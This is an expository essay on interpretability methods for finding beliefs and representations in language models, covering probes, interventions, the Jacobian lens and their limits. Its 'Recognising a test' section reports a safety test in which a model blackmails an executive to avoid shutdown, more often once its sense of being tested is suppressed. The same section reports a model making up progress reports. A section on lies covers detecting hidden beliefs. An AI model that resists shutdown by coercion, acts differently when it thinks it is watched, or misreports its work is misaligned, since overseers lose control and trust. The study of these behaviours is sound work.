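A probe for truth might also reveal that a model is outputting something it represents as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false sentences, but their data included no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann describe what happened when they added some. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

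Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported linear directions for truth that carry over from one topic to another. Garg's comparison supports their finding. He trained a classifier that used only the text on sentences about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on sentences about what Spanish words mean in English. Its accuracy was 49%, or chance, while the published probes reached 97%, closing 94% of the gap between the text-only classifier and perfect accuracy. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about cities also did well on negated translations.

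In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth takes up two dimensions. In a simplified version of their proposal, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction tracks t. The other tracks ts, which matches truth in affirmative statements and reverses it in negated ones. A probe that gives these directions weights a and b computes

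at + bts = t(a + bs)

On affirmative statements this is t(a + b), so training on them alone doesn't determine how a probe divides the weight between a and b. On negated statements it is t(a − b), so the probe classifies them correctly if a is larger, performs at chance if the two are equal, and gets them all wrong if b is larger.

Poulis and colleagues found the last of these in the early layers of Llama 3.1. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the negation-dependent one. The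 two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in the computation, at least in this model.

They also compared statements presented alone with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" Even without the question, probes separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly, so this information is present even when the model isn't asked for it. But for simple facts, the direction that separated true from false without the question was almost at right angles to the one found with it, and at some layers a probe trained without the question did much worse on statements that followed it. (The prompts ended in different punctuation marks, but making them the same didn't change this.) The representation that a probe finds without the question may therefore not be the one that would produce the model's answer.

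Probes did worse on harder statements. A probe trained on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For arithmetic, probes did well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and much worse on sums with two or three. A linear probe could not easily compute the sum itself, so its success with one operation suggests that the model checks simple sums without being prompted to.

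*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation, based on a one-layer network, for why a network trained to predict text tracks truth. Each training text contains two claims, which are either both true or both random, so the first is evidence about the second. The network develops a direction that separates true first claims from false ones, and uses it to adjust its confidence about the second. The direction therefore has a function, but "this text is reliable" would describe that function as well as "this claim is true".

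Lies are a harder test because a model's outputs contradict what it supposedly believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs, which he verified from their written reasoning. Probes that had detected lies fairly well in models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. A judge with access to the reasoning still did well, but partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up there. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

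As of 2026, there is good evidence of a truth direction for simple facts, but poor evidence that it is anything like a general record of what a model believes. Poulis and colleagues tested only fairly small models and only the last token of each prompt, so a more general direction may exist in larger models or at other tokens.

### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein ask what else a state would need to count as a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

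The first is accuracy, which means that what we decode should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to be right, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Accuracy isn't enough, because a probe for what experts believe could also be accurate.

If a model is coherent, for example, it should give "Paris is in France" a high probability only if it gives the negation a low one, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the probability. We can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Many things other than belief also pass this test, including "most Westerners believe this".

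Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail this requirement, even if it were perfectly reliable within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our benefit. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then we could decode its beliefs only on subjects where we already knew the answers.

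Researchers can test for these three standards by trying a probe on new sentences, negations and new subjects. The probe that reverses on negated statements fails on coherence, and the probes that don't carry over from short lists of cities to long ones are evidence against uniformity. But a failure may come from the probe, because a different decoding method might find a state that meets the standards better.

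The fourth standard is use: the model must rely on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use, which no probe can show. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammatical information. True beliefs help a model to deceive as well as to inform, so we can't say in advance how changing a belief should change the output.

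### Facts a model doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that are decodable from a model although it doesn't state them. They define knowledge by how well a method of scoring answers puts correct ones above incorrect ones. For a question q and a scoring method S, let

K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

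K is defined as an average over different wordings of a question, but they used only one wording of each question. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact, under this definition, if K = 1.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. An internal score can use activations, and theirs came from a linear probe applied after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score does.

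They gave three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
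|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. It was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama.

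For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

"Perfect knowledge" is a generous description of some of these cases, because K measures only the order of the answers' scores. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, so if we had used it to classify each answer separately, it would have labeled all six incorrect.

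The linear probe could not have learned the tested facts, such as who makes a particular bus, from its roughly 2,000 training questions, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps with the test. It might have learned to favour answers that the model was likely to give, since the correct answers in its training data were the model's first choices. But this bias can't explain the cases in which the model never gave the correct answer, because it would have favoured the incorrect ones.

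The wording may still have helped the probe. It could learn that married couples often have names from the same country, or that a product's name often includes its manufacturer's. A text-only baseline like Garg's would show how much of the ranking such patterns explain.

The researchers also supplied the answer, and the probe read activations that the model produced after processing the words "Volvo Buses". The probe's success therefore shows that the model can recognise the answer, but not that its activations represented Volvo Buses when it had processed only the question. This supports a standing representation, meaning only a capacity to form an active one, more than an active representation that the model did not output.

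### Answers with tiny probabilities

A phenomenalist might say that the model is still disposed to give the correct answer, but with a very low probability. If 1,000 attempts produce no correct answer, the probability is likely below 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is about 5%. But it isn't zero, because a language model gives every token some probability.

For the same reason, a tiny probability of giving an answer can't be enough to make the model disposed to give it. If it were, the model would also be disposed to say that Stellantis makes the bus, or that an aardvark does. We don't call a glass fragile if it has a one in a million chance of breaking when struck. The phenomenalist's definition requires the right answers to be highly probable, so the model does not meet it for this question.

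She can still look at answers to other questions. When asked to judge "Volvo Buses", the model assigns a 98% probability to the answer being correct, but it assigns the same probability to "BMW Group". Some other question might distinguish the two. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible external score, but they tested only three, so they haven't shown that the knowledge is missing from the output profile.

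It is hard to see how they could show this for the last layer. Under the diversity condition, anyone with the exact output probabilities could reproduce the scores of a linear probe on that layer, so the probe's score is in effect an external score. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, and Gekhman and colleagues chose whichever layer worked best.

### What a readout adds on each reading

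A narrow phenomenalist can use a readout to guess quickly what a model would answer, but if every relevant output conflicts with the readout, she has to go by the outputs. A broad phenomenalist can use a readout to investigate when the model works out the total in the story about the crates. She can apply a linear probe for the total before anyone asks for it, and again afterwards. If the probe works only afterwards, the model probably doesn't multiply until it is asked.

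An instrumentalist wants to know whether the readout does better than simpler tools. For the users' age and gender, a classifier that reads the conversation does about as well, so she has no reason to use activations. The probe for hidden knowledge is more useful. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when they chose the answer with the highest probability. This is a modest gain in finding correct answers, not in predicting what the model would have said.

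Probing tells a realist whether a state meets her first condition, that it carries the information. If a probe trained on the state succeeds, and does better than probes trained on an untrained network or on the text alone, the state is a candidate for what does the representing. She still has to change that state and see whether the network does anything differently.

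## Changing an internal state and observing what follows

Suppose researchers think that a language model works out (4 + 17) × 2 in two steps, and that a state in its middle layers holds the sum, 21. They run the model on this prompt, and it outputs 42. They run it on (3 + 5) × 6, where it outputs 48, and record the state in the same place. Then they run the first prompt again, replace the state with the recorded one, and let the later layers run from there.

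Before looking at the result, they write down what each hypothesis predicts:

| What the state holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| The final answer | 48 |
| Only the first number | (3 + 17) × 2 = 40 |
| Nothing that the later layers use | 42 |

Researchers should also plan a swap that ought to change nothing. If the original prompt has a sum of 21 and an output of 42, inserting the state from (20 + 1) × 6 should leave the output at 42, because the sum in that prompt is also 21. If the output changes, the state holds something besides the sum.

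Atticus Geiger and colleagues named this method the interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of prompts and count how often the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's output after the same swap.

An output of 16 would be good evidence because neither of the original runs produced it, and only the first hypothesis predicts it. A probe couldn't provide this evidence, since it might decode the sum from a state that the later layers don't use. With arithmetic, researchers can also choose prompts that separate the possible contents of a state, several of which changed together in the sentences about Mary and John.

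### Mine and yours

Kenneth Li and colleagues provided an early and influential example of changing a state to test its content in 2022. They trained a model on lists of moves from Othello games, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to recover from its internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more flexible, nonlinear ones did well.

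They then adjusted the activations until one of the nonlinear probes classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the model now predicted the moves that would be legal with that disc flipped. The model averaged about 0.1 mistakes per position, compared with about 2.7 when they left the activations alone and judged its predictions against the edited board. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

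In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly, and the researchers could change the model's predictions by adding a direction to its internal activations or subtracting one.

The labels matter because converting between them requires multiplication. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then cp is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. If the activations carry cp, a probe for colour has to multiply it by p, because (cp)p = c. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear one can only take weighted sums of the activations. The first probes were probably doing this multiplication, which converts "mine" into "black".

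An intervention on a single turn can't show whether a direction represents "black" or "mine", since changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" on Black's turn also changes it from black to white. We have to use the same direction on both players' turns. If it represents "black", adding it will always make the disc black. If it represents "mine", adding it will make the disc black on Black's turn and white on White's. We would expect the second result from a model that predicts both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are classified as "mine" or "yours".

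Both sets of labels describe the board correctly, and a good enough probe can recover either. The causal evidence favours one of them, as a realist about content would hope. But it doesn't favour "mine" over "belongs to whoever moves next", and a follower of Egan could use whichever gloss she found more helpful.

### Finding words that a model could say

Li and Nanda had to decide which concept to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers avoid this choice with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer.

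The researchers start by asking how a tiny change to the activations h_ℓ at one token would change the last layer's vector, both at that token and at every later one. The answer is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where they measure its effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result, and apply the model's own final matrix, W_U:

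lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The tokens at the top of the list are those that this activation would tend to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one prompt. For instance, a state for "spider" may raise the probability of "eight" in a question about legs, but in most contexts it raises the probability of "spider" more.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, applies the lens to a small Gemma model with 34 layers. After the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" is the top token in layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" appear at layer 25.

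A phenomenalist might like this method because it identifies states by the outputs they dispose the model to produce. But the lens's slopes come from other prompts and from changes to activations, so she would still have to question the model about this prompt to find out how it would answer.

To swap two concepts, the researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix V and find the activation's coordinates along them, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They exchange the two coordinates and put them back:

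h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ(c) is c with its entries exchanged. If the coordinates are 5 for "Spanish" and 1 for "French", they become 1 and 5. This isn't quite an interchange intervention, because nothing comes from another run. It also leaves the rest of h alone, including any other trace of Spanish.

### Which tasks use the state

Anthropic's researchers tried the Spanish swap and others like it on eight passages. Besides naming the wrong language and author, the model gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Answers to questions like these matched the swapped-in language in nearly every trial.

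The swap had little effect on how well the model continued the passage or detected a change of language. To test detection, the researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage. If the model detected the change by comparing each sentence with the state they had overwritten, the French sentence should have matched after the swap, but the model still detected the change.

The state therefore seems to matter when the model has to use the language to work out something else, such as an author. Writing the next Spanish word depends on something different. The same swap was strong enough to change the other answers, so a weak intervention alone doesn't explain why the continuation stayed the same.

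The model may still represent the passage's language when it continues the passage. The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage's tokens kept their original states, and the model can attend to them as it writes. A state for Spanish at those tokens, or one that the lens doesn't detect, could be guiding the continuation. Researchers could test this by changing the states at the passage's tokens and seeing whether the model switches to French.

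Another experiment applied the swap to every token. A model that continues text with lines of a fixed width has to track how many characters it has written. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46". After they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "65". The swap also changed its answer from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of the number. It didn't change where the model broke lines, but the lens found no numbers during that task, so there was hardly anything to swap. The two experiments have different weaknesses, and together they make it likely that routine continuation depends mainly on states the lens doesn't detect.

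The question can also change which states are present. When a passage needed a past-tense verb next, the model supplied one, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked when the events took place. By this method, the model represents that a passage is in Spanish even when nobody asks, but represents that it is in the past tense only when asked. It could still be using another state to choose the right verb.

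Another experiment compared the part of a concept's vector that the lens can describe with the rest. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to change its choice. The part the lens can describe accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation in the vector. Swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. That 5% disappeared when the researchers prevented the change from spreading to the part the lens can describe. For this task, then, a probe could succeed on the larger part of the vector but reveal little about what the model uses.

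### What the commentators accept

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The experts agree that the findings are important but differ about what the findings establish.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory. On this theory, information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They see the Spanish experiment as a close match, because the swap affects reports and flexible reasoning but not routine processing. They also list differences from the brain: Claude has no body and no lasting memory of particular events, and within a single pass through its layers, signals don't travel in loops.

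One of their suggestions led to an experiment in which the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Suppressing the direction for "France" in later layers made the model less likely to output "France" in both cases. Suppressing it in earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but when the model had to name a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often. The same word in the readout can therefore mark states with different roles at different layers. The later state is more like an intention to say "France", while the earlier one helps the model avoid saying it.

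Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes. They think the evidence is strong only for the weakest claim. The lens selects directions by their influence on outputs, so it isn't surprising that they are unusually influential. Butlin and his colleagues remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences.

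The lens also depends on the vocabulary. It has separate directions for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", while the model may have one state for dogs in general and another for sheepdogs. The word in the readout is therefore a rough guide to what the state represents.

Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He and two collaborators tried to repeat the experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Several worked, including those on translation, though some effects were weak. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the replication had mistakes or the model was less capable.

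His results on two-step questions show why a successful swap can be ambiguous. Suppose the model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. Swapping "France" for another country changes the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the country. But the model might instead combine a general direction for French things with one for capitals, reaching "Paris" without an intermediate step. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the country. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as we would expect if Claude computes the intermediate concept first.

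### Recognising a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing an assistant with access to a company's email, will blackmail an executive. The assistant learns that he is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. While the model was still reading the prompt, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout.

Anthropic's researchers listed words from the readouts that suggest a test, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "scenario". They removed these words' directions from the activations at every token in the middle layers, then ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the test. The share of runs in which its written reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. In most runs the altered model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

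The unaltered model usually mentioned the test in its reasoning, so this is only partly a case of unspoken awareness. In a better example, from another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, and an auditing program returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these and reported progress it had made up. The readout at the search results included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", the last presumably from "prompt injection", which means planting text to manipulate a model. The model apparently registered the deception without mentioning it, but the published account rests on a readout, so it doesn't show that this internal state caused the omission.

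The blackmail experiment mainly compared the altered model with the unaltered one. Nanda offers the mundane explanation that removing the direction for "test" may simply stop the model from writing the word. If the model hasn't written "this is clearly a test", it continues its reasoning from different text and may reach a different decision. Forbidding the words in the output might have had much the same effect.

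Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. It didn't mention one in about 52 of its 180 runs. If the blackmail rate in those runs had been 13 in 180, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. But the 180 runs came from only six prompts, so they aren't fully independent, and the ones that don't mention a test may differ from the rest in other ways.

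Two useful controls would be to block the same words from the output while leaving the activations alone and, separately, to remove an equal number of unrelated directions. Anthropic's researchers used random changes of similar size as controls in some of their other experiments. They also had a good control, the original model, when they trained a model to state ethical principles on reflection. The trained model's dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, but the same removal left the original model's score at 0.25, so the removal didn't simply make any model less honest.

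It is also unclear what the suppressed states represent. "Fake" and "fictional" could mean that the scenario is a test, that it is a story, or that the emails are forged, and each of these might make blackmail less likely. Varying them separately, for example by having a real user forward a forged email, would show which of them the model represents.

### Competing answers

Amplifying a state can also reveal its role. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a false answer to a question before asking it. For example, they told a model that, according to the BBC, New York is France's capital, then asked it what the capital was. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. They wanted to know whether the answer it settled on was already stronger inside the model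 while it was reasoning.

To measure this, they took the activations at each layer for each token of the reasoning and inserted them into a second run. The prompt for that run was "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the inserted activations replaced those for "x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they gave that layer and token a score of 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The dominance of an answer b during a piece of reasoning g is its average score:

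BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_ℓ,i, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and ψ is the score for one layer and token. Subtracting the dominance of New York from that of Paris shows which is higher.

The researchers attributed the false claim to sources of varying reliability, or told the model whether to trust the user. These changes affected which answer was dominant, and dominance predicted the final answer. When the researchers amplified one of the answers inside the model, they steered the final answer 66.7 to 85.4% of the time. Some prompts mentioned the wrong answer neutrally, such as "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan. These prompts help separate the effect of a false claim from that of merely reading a name.

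Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these states beliefs because they guide what the model does. But a state for New York may be active because the model is considering New York in order to reject it. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Amplifying the state may also just make the words "New York" more likely, as Nanda suspects about tests. A model that believed New York was the capital of France should also place the French parliament there and recommend flying there to visit the president's official residence. If amplifying the same state also produced those answers, that would be better evidence of a belief.

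### More than one explanation

Even when every swap has the predicted effect, another explanation might have predicted the same effects. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network under interventions, and the same algorithm fitted several places in the network.

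For example, a network might output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It could compute this as "at least one is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second is on without the first". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, but a small network may have states that match both.

We can look for a swap that would distinguish between the candidate explanations, as the prompts in the arithmetic example do. This won't always work, but a representation claim may not need a unique explanation. If every remaining candidate has a state that encodes the sum, we can be confident that the network encodes the sum while remaining unsure about the rest. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. An instrumentalist would say that uniqueness doesn't matter in that case.

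In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, leaving aside which algorithm that is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, allowing for any linear map between them. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should win only about half the time. They repeat the comparison starting from the second network. After n rounds of both comparisons, in which the variants win s times in total, the score is

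1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if the variants win exactly half of the 2n comparisons, and 0 if they always win.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same method scored high with one another. Networks that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with networks that used counting. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another, Pythia models scored 0.92 with one another, and models from different families scored 0.13. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

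This is a promising way to apply a finding from a small model to a large one that is harder to study. It doesn't solve Méloux's problem, because two networks can share an algorithm without anyone knowing which algorithm it is. For the language models, the method also relied on earlier work to identify which parts matter for the task.

### Mappings that do the work

Researchers making an interchange intervention have to specify which part of the activations corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if this mapping is unrestricted. The problem resembles Newman's objection.

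In the addition example, if different prompts always produce different activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the prompt from the activations and do the addition itself. When the researchers change the sum to 8, the mapping can find and insert activations that make the later layers output 16. The swap then succeeds even though the mapping did the arithmetic. Sutter and colleagues found mappings that worked perfectly on sentences like the one about Mary and John, even in language models with random weights, which can't complete those sentences.

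The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This has some justification, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a linear mapping finds information that the next layer could easily use. A linear mapping also can't do much computation itself.

But a network might store information in a form that no linear mapping can find. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes and kept the labels "black" and "white", they might have concluded that the Othello model did not represent the board. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a strict limit on the mapping may miss real representations, a loose one may find representations that aren't there, and there is no principled way to set the limit.

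Researchers can avoid setting an arbitrary limit on the mapping's complexity by starting with simple mappings, gradually allowing more complicated ones, testing each on new inputs, and running the same search on an untrained network. A mapping that works equally well with random weights is no evidence about what training produced. The Othello case also suggests trying new labels before a more complicated mapping, since the labels "mine" and "yours" made a linear mapping work.

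### States that never occur

An intervention may put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a particularly misleading form of this problem.

A network could have one input x, a hidden layer (x, x, 0), and an output that adds the first and third hidden units, so the output is x. The second unit carries x but doesn't affect the output, which would change if the third unit were not always 0. The direction (0, 1, 1) combines the second and third units, and a probe along it recovers x. If researchers run the network with x = 0 and swap in the value along this direction from a run with x = 10, the hidden layer becomes (0, 5, 5) and the output changes from 0 to 5. The network normally gets x only from the first unit, even though these results suggest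 that it uses the x carried along this direction.

Here the researchers could discover their mistake by changing each unit separately, or by noticing that the third unit is never 5 in an ordinary run. Such checks are harder in a language model, where nobody knows in advance which parts to separate. An unusual state isn't always misleading. The Othello model predicted the right moves on boards that could never occur in a game.

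The Spanish passage with a French state may also be something that Claude never encounters. But if the swap had merely damaged the model, we would expect nonsense rather than Victor Hugo, "Bonjour" and the franc. It is harder to rule out that the swap produced these answers through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Another of Anthropic's experiments provides some evidence against this. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 192 trials and got the predicted answer in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most of the failures were in cases where the original concept was weak in the readout before the swap. We would expect this pattern if the model normally uses these states when they are present and relies on something else when they are not.
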